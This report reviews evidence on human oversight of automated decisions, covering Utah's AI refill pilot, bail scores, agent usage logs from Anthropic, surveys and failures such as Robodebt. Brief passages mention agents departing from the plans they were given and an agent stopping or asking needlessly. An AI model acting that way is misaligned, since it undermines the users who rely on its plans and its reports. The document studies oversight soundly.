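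A patient first proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system compares the label with a prescription database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It refers the case to a doctor if the database shows a different dose, if the answers conflict or if the case falls outside its guidelines. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can send any renewal back to a doctor.

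| Phase | Doctors' review in the original agreement | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy | First 250 patients |
| 2 | Every decision, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients |
| 3 | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month | From then on |

The state later tightened phase 1. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions and the office's approval before it can move on. The state also took two drugs off the list. Requiring 250 prescriptions per group is sensible, because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs could have provided almost no evidence on some of the riskier ones. Even if all 250 renewals in a group were free of serious errors, however, the office could only rule out a serious error rate above about 1.2 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

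In phase 3, reviews will do more to measure errors than to prevent them. If doctors check a random 10 percent of renewals, nine out of ten dangerous ones will go unreviewed. With 1,000 renewals a month and one dangerous error among them, they would see one about every ten months.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and recommended suspending the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI* (2026), saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That is a fair defence of phase 1, but the board was worried about phase 2, when the AI begins authorising refills by itself.

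The results published in May cover the first five months, all in phase 1. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases. Doctors considered 31 percent of the referrals they assessed overly cautious.

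The 97 percent figure is flattering because Doctronic sent a second doctor only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fair check would also send some of the approved renewals to a second doctor. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic and were judging a decision the AI had already made, using information it had collected. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck for the medical board, states that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The rate of agreement between doctors is a better benchmark than perfect agreement, but doctors could also reach that rate by deferring to the AI. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

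The doctors' limited information may matter more than who employs them. The American College of Physicians argues that a doctor sometimes discovers from a refill request that a patient is getting worse. A regular doctor might remember that the patient looked frail in March, but a Doctronic reviewer sees only the answers to the system's questions and the prescription data. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the AI should need access to the patient's health record, and the slides list stronger record requirements among the changes to the pilot. However, the agreement notes that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, so the AI's questions may be more thorough than what they replace.

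The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents after about three months. It also found no robust evidence of benefit, because the office had postponed most measurements of benefit to later phases. The pilot's first term ended in October 2026, and the state had to make a new decision for it to continue. The published figures don't cover renewals that went out before a doctor had seen them.

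A doctor's name appears on every renewal in all three phases. The original agreement promised that the state would not enforce certain rules on professional misconduct against doctors whose only role was to be the named prescriber. In phase 3, such a doctor could be named on thousands of renewals without influencing any of them, and the promise would give the doctor less reason than usual to worry about this.

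Utah has meanwhile extended the approach to first prescriptions. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a pilot by Nolla Health for acne creams. A doctor approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued and checks those for the next 500 daily after the AI has issued them. After that, a sample is checked weekly. The AI can choose only among treatments that doctors have approved, so people make more of the decision in advance by setting rules. Under the state's rules for such pilots, the company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours and return to full review by doctors.

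### Comparing judges with a score when outcomes are missing

American judges decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant can go home before trial. Many courts give them a score estimating the risk that the defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again, along with a recommendation. To tell whether a judge was right to override the recommendation, researchers need to know what the defendant did after release, which they can't observe if the judge kept him in jail.

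Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way around this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. In the court they studied, cases go to judges almost at random, so all judges face defendants who are equally risky on average. Suppose one judge releases 70 percent of defendants and 14 percent of those released commit misconduct. For a second judge the figures are 80 and 16 percent, and for a third they are 90 and 18 percent. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 20 percent, an estimate of the misconduct rate among all defendants, including those who stayed in jail.

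That estimate fills in the missing outcomes. Of the 20 expected cases of misconduct per 100 defendants, 9.8 are among the 70 the first judge released (70 × 0.14). The other 10.2 must be among the 30 she detained, so about 34 percent of them would have committed misconduct, compared with 20 percent if she had chosen whom to detain at random. Similar estimates for defendants with the same score show how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the same number of people strictly by score.

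By this standard, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, with most of their overrides no better than random, while the other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. The method depends on the line continuing as expected up to a release rate of 100 percent, an assumption that is safer when some judges already release nearly everyone. It also counts a judge as mistaken if she had a goal other than preventing misconduct, such as letting a single parent go home to her children.

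*Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In 1,891 cases, chance determined whether the judge received a score called the Public Safety Assessment before choosing between release on a signature and cash bail. The score had little overall effect on decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There were hints that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky.

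To deal with missing outcomes, Imai and colleagues divided defendants into types by how they would behave under each decision. Some would commit misconduct only if the judge were lenient, some would do so whatever she decided, and some never would. Nobody can observe a defendant's type, so the researchers estimated the proportion of each by assuming that the recorded facts captured everything that affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. They then tested how much the results would change if the judge had known something relevant that wasn't recorded.

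A later analysis of the same trial by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, needs weaker assumptions. If 1,000 cases are randomly assigned to include the score and 1,000 to omit it, both groups will contain about the same number of people who would commit misconduct if released on a signature. Nobody knows that number, but if 100 of these people are released without the score and 90 with it, the judge must have set bail for about ten more of them when she had the score. The same subtraction works for people who would have behaved well. Researchers can therefore measure the change in the judge's errors without knowing how many errors she made.

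The recommendations did not improve the judge's accuracy, and following the algorithm alone would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. This does not necessarily contradict the finding about the 90 percent, because the two studies cover different courts and test different uses of an algorithm. Angelova and colleagues used the algorithm to select whom to release but kept the number of releases at the judge's own rate. The Dane County analysis tested the recommendations as issued, including their cut-off, and found that they called for cash bail unnecessarily often for non-white defendants. A score that ranks people well can still lead to poor recommendations if the people who set the rules choose a poor cut-off.

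The small effect in Dane County is less surprising because the score uses the defendant's age, current charge and record, most of which the judge already had. She also saw the score in only some cases, and may have learned its logic and applied it to the rest, which would shrink the measured difference.

### Wrong scores at a child abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether to send an investigator when someone reports possible child abuse. Since 2016, a tool has used public records to estimate the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home, which it shows screeners as a score from 1 to 20. For the highest scores, an investigation is the default, and screeners need a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

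For a time, a technical fault fed some wrong inputs into the tool, so screeners unknowingly saw some scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared decisions on correctly and wrongly scored calls. Screeners overrode the tool more often when its score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval.

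Screeners who ignored the tool completely would also appear to be good at resisting its errors, so De-Arteaga and colleagues first checked whether it had changed decisions. Decisions did move towards the tool's scores after the county introduced it, so the screeners were using the scores, and they still caught some of the mistakes. However, the study measures mistakes against the corrected score rather than what happened to the children, and agreement with a properly working formula is only a proxy for a good decision.

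Two later studies come closer to measuring outcomes. Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, found that the tool alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and that the screeners reduced it to 9 percent. Grimon and Mills, in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial of a similar tool elsewhere. Fewer children later went to hospital with injuries when the screening teams could see the score, although the teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores.

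### When an override is worth having

The screeners could resist wrong scores because they had separate information from a phone call, in which a neighbour or teacher had just described what was happening. The fault in the database did not affect the call. Angelova and colleagues found that the judges who beat the algorithm were more likely to use relevant private information. But a judge also sees how a defendant dresses and speaks, and may give this too much weight. The Utah reviewers have little separate information, whether useful or misleading.

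A judge also learns about only one kind of mistake. If a man she released commits a crime, it may make the news, but no one will ever tell her that a man she detained would have turned up for his hearing. This could push her towards detention over the years. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, the weaker judges reacted more strongly to dramatic events, as one would expect if they learned mainly from headlines. Courts could use the estimates described above to show judges how their detention decisions compare with the score.

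Incentives have a similar effect. A judge takes the blame for a release that goes wrong, while the defendant bears the harm of an unnecessary detention. At Doctronic, reviewers' time costs the company money, and high agreement brings it closer to the phase when it needs fewer reviewers. Utah's office writes its contracts so that companies gain nothing from referring fewer cases, but it can hardly stop them from saving on doctors' wages. This is a good reason for someone outside the company to choose and pay the reviewers.

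The evidence on reviewers' time is mostly indirect. Bail hearings often last only minutes, which leaves a judge little chance to find a fact that would justify an override. At the hotline, having to persuade a supervisor did not stop screeners from seeking an override when they had a reason. MASAI's rule reserved the second radiologist for the few mammograms with the highest scores, which seems a better use of scarce time than a hurried look at every mammogram.

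### Skill after months of routine use

Each of these arrangements relies on people who learned to do the job without the tool. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied whether that ability lasts. A colonoscopy is a camera examination of the bowel in which the doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres began using software that marks possible growths on the screen in real time. The endoscopist still controls the camera and decides what to remove, so by the usual definitions she remains fully in the loop.

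The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards, when they were working without software they had become used to. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 6-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

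Other explanations remain possible because the study compared two periods and did not randomise exposure to AI. No similar group of endoscopists went without the software throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered detection. Critics pointed out that the centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths. The patients may also have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments did not capture.

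The examinations with AI in the second period are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of these 734 patients, a lower rate than the same centres had recorded without AI a few months earlier. The difference could be chance. But such software normally raises detection, so the lower rate fits a change in patients or workload at least as well as a loss of skill. A loss of skill could still explain it if the doctors had started to look less carefully whether or not the software was on.

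Doctors who have done thousands of examinations are unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. A change in attention seems more plausible, as they may have scanned the picture less actively because they expected a marker to appear. Lost attention might return after a few days without the software, while lost skill would require retraining. A hospital could find out which it is by randomly assigning some endoscopists to regular weeks without AI and comparing everyone's unaided detection rates a year later.

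## Records of use and surveys of what people want to keep

In hospitals and courts, researchers can follow a small number of professionals closely. Software companies can follow hundreds of thousands of users, but their logs mostly record whether someone approved, refused or interrupted an agent, and rarely how the work turned out. In surveys, people say which decisions they would like to keep for themselves, and their answers do not always match the logs.

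### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from the coding agent Claude Code and from agents that Anthropic's customers build on its models. The company could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but for customers' agents it could see only tool calls, which are single uses of a tool, such as running code or sending a message. A language model labelled the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it themselves.

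People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent take every action without their approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

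Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions follows almost automatically from switching approvals off. Users who no longer approve each command can't stop the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

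Heavy users may have differed from other users from the start. The analysis covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published it in February had averaged about five a day. Someone who used the agent that often may have let it run freely in their first week. The default setting also matters, because auto mode was not yet on by default and users had to switch approvals off themselves.

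Anthropic also classified 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user had enough help to carry on alone. If those shares hold for experienced users, those users interrupt to supply context or a correction in about three of every 100 turns.

The agent also stops itself. On complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35 percent of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Such a question can let the user influence the method before the agent commits to one. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and a count of questions doesn't measure how often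 it should have asked but didn't.

Most of this supervision covers short stretches of work, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. Only the longest 0.1% of turns became much longer, rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

### Human involvement in a million tool calls

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them, and 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

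Anthropic treats the 73 percent as an upper bound. When it checked the labels, the model was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, it could count a message that a person wrote and the agent only had to sort. However, a customer might also review the work later in a system that Anthropic can't see, and the figure would miss that review.

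Even at 0.8 percent, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would take one or two irreversible ones. We also can't tell from the two averages whether people were involved in those irreversible actions. People were involved in 87 percent of calls for the simplest tasks but 67 percent for complex work.

Sampling by tool call gives most weight to agents that make many calls, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample. A lender's agent that makes five calls and then releases a loan would have little effect on the figures, so they are a poor guide to how closely people supervise payments.

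### Why users reject plans and approve commands

In Anthropic's usage figures from August 2026, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of requests to run an action but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. It is tempting to conclude that people review plans far more carefully, but a rejection rate mixes the quality of the proposals with the quality of the review. Let b be the share of proposals that the user has good reason to refuse, d the share of those that she does refuse, and f the share of acceptable proposals that she refuses anyway. Then

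rejection rate = b × d + (1 − b) × f.

If users never refuse an acceptable plan, so that f is zero, a rate of 39 percent could mean that 39 percent of plans are unsuitable and users catch all of them, or that 78 percent are unsuitable and users catch half.

By the same formula, if real users caught only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, and refused nothing else, a refusal rate of 3 percent would imply that 22 percent of all commands were dangerous, which is implausible. Most refusals of single commands therefore probably have another cause, such as the user wanting the work done differently.

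The 97 percent figure covers only the requests that users still see, and users have turned off many that they found pointless. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking them. Most of these rules are so broad that they allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks.

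Users have more to disagree with in a plan than in a command. A command's safety depends mostly on the computer system, but the right plan depends on what the user wants, which the agent has to guess. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, since nobody has built anything yet, and a user who likes most of it may reject it just to get one part changed.

Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners, whose answers suggest that plan review is often shallow. Six described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or passing them through, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. They often checked whether the agent had understood the request but not whether its proposal would work. One described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction recorded deep in another team's documentation. The plan didn't mention the restriction,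 so a reviewer couldn't notice the problem from the plan alone.

Not every tool has a high rejection rate, either. Felder and colleagues cite another coding tool, HULA, whose users approved 82 percent of the plans it generated. The two tools differ in their users and tasks, and possibly in what counts as a rejection.

The most likely explanation for the 39 percent is that people reject plans mainly because the agent has misjudged what they want. These rejections change what the agent does, but they are weak evidence that people find technical mistakes or hidden choices of method. An analyst might reject a plan that answers the wrong question and still accept the agent's choice of measure, as most analysts did in the farming trial.

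A tool's design can direct users' attention to the parts of a plan that matter most. Felder and colleagues built a tool that separates a plan's assumptions from its details and labels each assumption by its evidence, such as a file the agent has read or a check it has yet to run. Users can reject a single assumption, comment on a sentence or add a test that the finished software must pass. In an experiment with 16 developers, people using the tool made more of their requests about how the software should behave and how to verify it, and fewer about how the plan was presented. They also felt more in control but took longer.

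### Who decides what in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures influence by attributing each meaningful decision in a coding session to the person or the agent. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed and attributed the decisions. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write.

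On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to build) and 20 percent of the execution decisions (how to build it). A typical session had about four exchanges, and the agent took around ten actions in each. When the agent made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per exchange, compared with eight when the user kept control of execution.

The 70 percent is probably a better measure of who stated a decision than of who came up with it. If the agent recommends an approach and the user writes "yes, do that", the model has to attribute the decision to one of them. It may also miss choices the agent made but didn't mention. Each decision counts once, so naming a page could count as much as choosing which customers' data to use. The analysis also excludes sessions that ran without a user to talk to, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share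 of activity.

People who knew more about the subject delegated more with each instruction. An expert's typical message set off 12 actions, and a novice's set off five. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a success as verified if a model judged that the user had achieved her goal and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. After adjusting for the kind and value of the work, novices met that standard in 15 percent of sessions, while users at intermediate level or above met it in 28 to 33 percent.

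Part of this gap may be circular, because the model estimated a user's expertise from the same conversation, partly from whether she corrected the agent or the agent corrected her. A user whose session went smoothly for other reasons could therefore look more expert than she was.

Programming knowledge mattered less than might be expected. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else. A bank choosing someone to direct a lending agent may do better with an experienced credit officer than with a programmer who has never assessed a loan.

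### Consequential work in chat conversations

Chat assistants mostly give answers, and the user decides what to do with them. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's chat service from two weeks in April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis with its own privacy tool and gave the Stanford researchers grouped results.

A model scored how critical each task was, based on whether anyone could undo the result, who would see it and how much damage an error could do. It then placed the task in one of four tiers.

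| Tier | What it covers | Share of tasks | Users who mainly reworked the AI's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Private and fully reversible | 20% | 46% |
| Operational | Moderate stakes, within a team | 24% | 49% |
| Consequential | Affects outsiders, is hard to undo or is costly internally | 44% | 60% |
| High stakes | Irreversible, or with major public, financial or legal effects | 12% | 52% |

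The top two tiers make up 56 percent of the conversations that contained a task to act on. Since 34 percent of all conversations contained no such task, consequential work makes up about 37 percent of the total. It was most common in legal and financial guidance, where about a quarter of conversations were high-stakes.

People did more work when more was at stake. High-stakes conversations averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for ephemeral ones, and the share of users who took the output without changes fell from 21 to 13 percent. But fewer users reworked the output in the high-stakes tier than in the consequential tier below it, and the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11 percent in the consequential tier to 21 percent in the high-stakes tier.

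Shao and colleagues worry that oversight could weaken where errors do the most harm. A less worrying explanation is that high-stakes conversations more often involve advice, which people need to understand before they use it. Someone who asks what a clause in a contract means may be acting sensibly, particularly if she then calls a lawyer, but researchers can't tell from the conversation what she does next.

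The model also classified 72 percent of conversations at the fourth level of the Human Agency Scale, which here means only that the person directed and the AI assisted. The figure describes how people behaved and does not show that 72 percent of the tasks needed a person.

It is also an easy standard to meet, because a chatbot user writes every request and decides what to do with every answer. A user can direct a conversation in that sense and still leave the method to the AI. Most users gave fairly vague goals, and 41 percent asked for the whole output at once. The AI worked largely alone in 58.7 percent of conversations about making presentations, the highest share, but in only 4.9 percent of those about personal medical guidance.

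The model's labels may be inaccurate. For each label, the researchers compared the model's answers with their own on ten conversations from another dataset. Agreement began at 56 percent, and they rewrote the instructions until it reached 100 percent on those same conversations. Even if the model had labeled ten new conversations correctly, its error rate could still be 25 percent. The broad trend across the tiers is more believable than any single percentage.

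### Where developers set the limit

Researchers can use surveys to ask what limits people would set if the software let them. For *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues asked Microsoft developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models then placed each answer on a five-level scale, and the majority determined its level. This produced 1,535 answers about particular tasks from 448 developers.

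At level 1, AI has no role, and at level 2 it only makes suggestions. At level 3, it produces work that takes effect only after the developer approves it. At level 4, it acts unless the developer objects, and at level 5 it acts with minimal human involvement. Each answer counted as the highest level the developer would accept.

The highest level of autonomy developers would accept was level 3 or lower in 74 percent of answers, level 4 in 10 percent and level 5 in 16 percent. They accepted the most autonomy for testing, security checks and similar work. The median answer was level 2 for design and planning, and for work with people. Some wanted no AI at all in mentoring, which one developer called "a human thing that shouldn't be handed off to technology".

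Choudhuri and colleagues also found that developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work, even if they could approve it. Developers who identified with a task and enjoyed it were less willing to let AI decide without their approval, while those who found it demanding were more willing. Fear of blame therefore seems to affect whether developers let AI produce the work at all, while pride in the craft affects whether they let it decide without approval. A company could reduce fear of blame by stating who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, but that would not change the preferences of developers who enjoy designing systems.

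All the measured factors together, including the kind of task, explained only about 7 percent of the variation in ceilings. Adding stable differences between individuals raised that to 49 percent. Two developers with the same task may want very different arrangements, which is an argument for letting them adjust the level within limits the company sets.

Choudhuri and colleagues emailed 8,000 developers and received 1,193 responses, then dropped 412 people because they had written too little. The people who remained may hold stronger views than their colleagues, since they were willing to write at length about what AI should not do. Two researchers recoded the answers of 67 participants and agreed closely with the models, so the coding was at least consistent. But the answers may not show how much control developers want, because a developer who wrote that AI should write her tests may never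 have considered whether she wanted to approve them.

### What the public and other workers would hand over

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) put a similar question to 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person considered one scenario from each of nine areas of life and said how much of the task an AI should do if it could do all of it. People would hand over the entire task in 15 percent of the answers and none of it in 16 percent.

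How much people wanted the AI to do varied widely by area. On a scale from 0 (nothing) to 4 (everything), the average was 2.40 for travel and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. People wanted the AI to do more if they trusted it more or expected to save money, and less if they feared that automation would make life less fulfilling. Worry about privacy did not predict the answers once the analysis accounted for the other factors.

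Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. Their coding of the written answers only partly supports this. Respondents asked for help or collaboration in 66.2 percent of answers and for the AI to carry out the task in 48 percent, with some asking for both. They explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8 percent. More respondents may have wanted a final say than mentioned it, because the question did not mention approval and the researchers did not ask it of people who wanted no AI.

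People may not think about approval until they have watched an agent act. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. After each task, they rated how much they wanted it to ask before acting, from 1 to 5. Sending an email to a professor scored 4.65, and no other task scored above 2.85. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have shown him the text first.

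The researchers had designed a different task, identifying the right version of an assignment to submit, to have the highest stakes, but it received the lowest score for approval, 2.40. In that task the agent only named a file, so the student could check it before anything happened. The email reached another person and couldn't be taken back, and Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these mattered more. The students also rated the email the least successful of the five results, so its quality may have added to their discomfort.

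Wheeler and colleagues' respondents were most willing to automate communication completely, choosing that option in 25.3 percent of answers. This does not directly contradict the students' reaction, because the scenarios and the people differed. Still, an employer who wants to know which approvals staff will want to keep should let them try the agent before asking.

People often want to keep control even when they trust an AI. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) reports 392 trials in which people could reject AI help, accept it and verify the result, or delegate fully. They delegated fully in 12.2 percent of trials. Even when their trust was high, they rejected the help or verified the result 79.3 percent of the time.

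The largest survey of workers dates from early 2025, when Shao and colleagues asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks in their own occupations. For 46.1 percent of the tasks, the average worker favoured automation, most often to free time for more valuable work. For 47.5 percent, workers preferred more human involvement than AI experts considered necessary.

That gap may be weaker evidence of what workers want than it appears. Respondents judged how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which depends partly on what AI can do. A worker who had tried only a weak chatbot could reasonably answer that she would be needed throughout. The experts' ratings also date from early 2025, before the current agents existed.

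*The Delegation Divide* (2026) gives a newer estimate. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had two language models rate 18,796 work tasks against what publicly available agents could do in October 2026, and weighted the results by employment in 146 countries. By this measure, agents could do at least a substantial part of the tasks that take up 35.2 percent of working time, but could complete from start to finish only tasks that take up 2.5 percent. For most of the work that agents could take on, someone still has to choose which part a person keeps. The models rated technical feasibility, and a person who rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers mostly agreed with them.

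### Comparing what people say with what they do

The surveys and the logs cover different people, so a comparison can only be rough. Comparing them separately for each kind of decision makes the results easier to interpret.

| Decision | What people say they want | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| What to build and which approach to take | Developers mostly want AI only to make suggestions | Users make about 70% of planning decisions and reject 39% of plans |
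| Whether finished work takes effect | Most developers want to approve it first | Claude Code's logs reveal little about later review |
| Routine single actions | Students feel little need for approval | Users approve 97% of requests, and many switch the requests off |
| Irreversible actions that other people will see | Students strongly want approval | Irreversible actions are rare, and nobody has published how often a person approves them |

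Developers can want to approve an AI's work without wanting to approve each action. In about three quarters of their survey answers, they would let AI go no further than doing work that needs their approval, yet experienced Claude Code users run over 40 percent of their sessions without approving anything. These findings are compatible because a developer can let an agent run every command, then read the finished code and decide whether to approve it before it reaches customers.

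That arrangement protects her only if she reads the result. One of the practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed spent less than five minutes on a plan because he would inspect the code line by line. Another barely looked at the code because he had already seen the plan. Each habit is defensible by itself, but someone who combines them reviews almost nothing. Reading the plan also can't fully replace reading the code, because agents may not follow it. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs in which agents frequently departed from the plans they were given.

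People's stated wishes also fail to predict who uses AI. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 percent of use on Anthropic's chat service around the end of 2024. Some of those occupations may be small, and early users were disproportionately programmers. But a company that studied only the people who already use agents when designing its controls would learn little about what others want to keep.

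All the large records come from one provider, which also sells the agents and has an interest in showing that users supervise them well or that software can supervise them instead. People who chose a rival's agent, or whose employer chose their agent, may behave differently. More seriously, none of these records shows whether an intervention was right. An interruption can rescue the work or spoil it, and a rejected plan may have been better than the one that replaced it.

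A bank could find out at modest cost by saving each plan that an officer rejected, along with the version she finally accepted, and asking a second officer to choose between them without knowing which was which. If the second officer preferred the original about half the time, the rejections probably reflected differences in preference more than errors in the plans. The rejections would still have value, because a bank is entitled to have its preferences followed, but its managers should then not count plan review as protection against the agent's mistakes.

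## Accidents, court rulings and legal duties

Investigations of serious failures can provide some of the information missing from usage records. Investigators question the people involved, read their emails and work out who could have stopped the harm.

Three well-documented failures, in welfare administration, road testing and software, don't show how often such failures happen. Nobody investigates the nights when a bored operator looked up in time, so those nights don't appear in crash reports. Nobody can rerun the events with a more attentive person, either. The three cases are therefore better evidence about how human involvement fails than about how much of it is worthwhile.

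### A faulty rule without case checks

In Australia, welfare payments depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. The tax office often knows only what an employer paid over a longer period, such as a year. A government scheme known as Robodebt got around this by assuming that people earned the same amount every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Her employer reported $26,000 for the year, so the system assigned her $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. It then treated her as having failed to report $13,000 while on benefits, and calculated a debt.

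*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces the overview from the official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). The government had compared tax and welfare records before Robodebt, but a mismatch only gave officers a reason to investigate. They examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for exact payments. Under Robodebt, a mismatch became a debt unless the recipient explained it. From September 2016, the system sent 20,000 notices a week.

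Recipients had little chance to object. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of recipients made contact. By late January 2017, 76 percent of people subject to the online system (99,404) had debts based on averaging.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* quotes the Royal Commission, which called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did". But the rule for calculating debts was also wrong. In 2015, before the online system existed, staff decided each case in a manual version of the scheme, and they still relied on the tax data when a recipient did not respond. Earlier officers had done better because their job included finding out what the person had really earned.

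The existing staff could not have checked every mismatch. An internal email from 2014, quoted in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), put the number of mismatches for one year at 260,000 and said there was enough staff for about 30,000 reviews. The department could have kept reviewing the riskiest files and left the rest alone. That would probably have cost little, since the Royal Commission thought the files already reviewed had yielded most of the recoverable money.

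People noticed the fault at the level of goals and rules before the scheme began. In November 2014, a policy official in the Department of Social Services wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation", because the law required a fortnightly assessment. The department's lawyers gave a similar but more cautious opinion in December. Meanwhile, the Department of Human Services, which was designing the scheme, calculated that averaging increased debts by 13 percent. The proposal that reached the Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging.

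The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while they prepared the proposal, and that another misled the Ombudsman in 2017. In April of that year, the Ombudsman concluded that the system complied with the law. The system ran until November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts 220,439 reviews in the online phase before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards, so stopping in early 2017 would have prevented about four in five of them.

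### A monitor with little to do

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, which put her on the loop. The operator had been on the road for about 19 minutes. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its official findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

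KQED reported from the preliminary findings that the car's sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the software could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path with 1.2 seconds left, when it was too late to brake safely.

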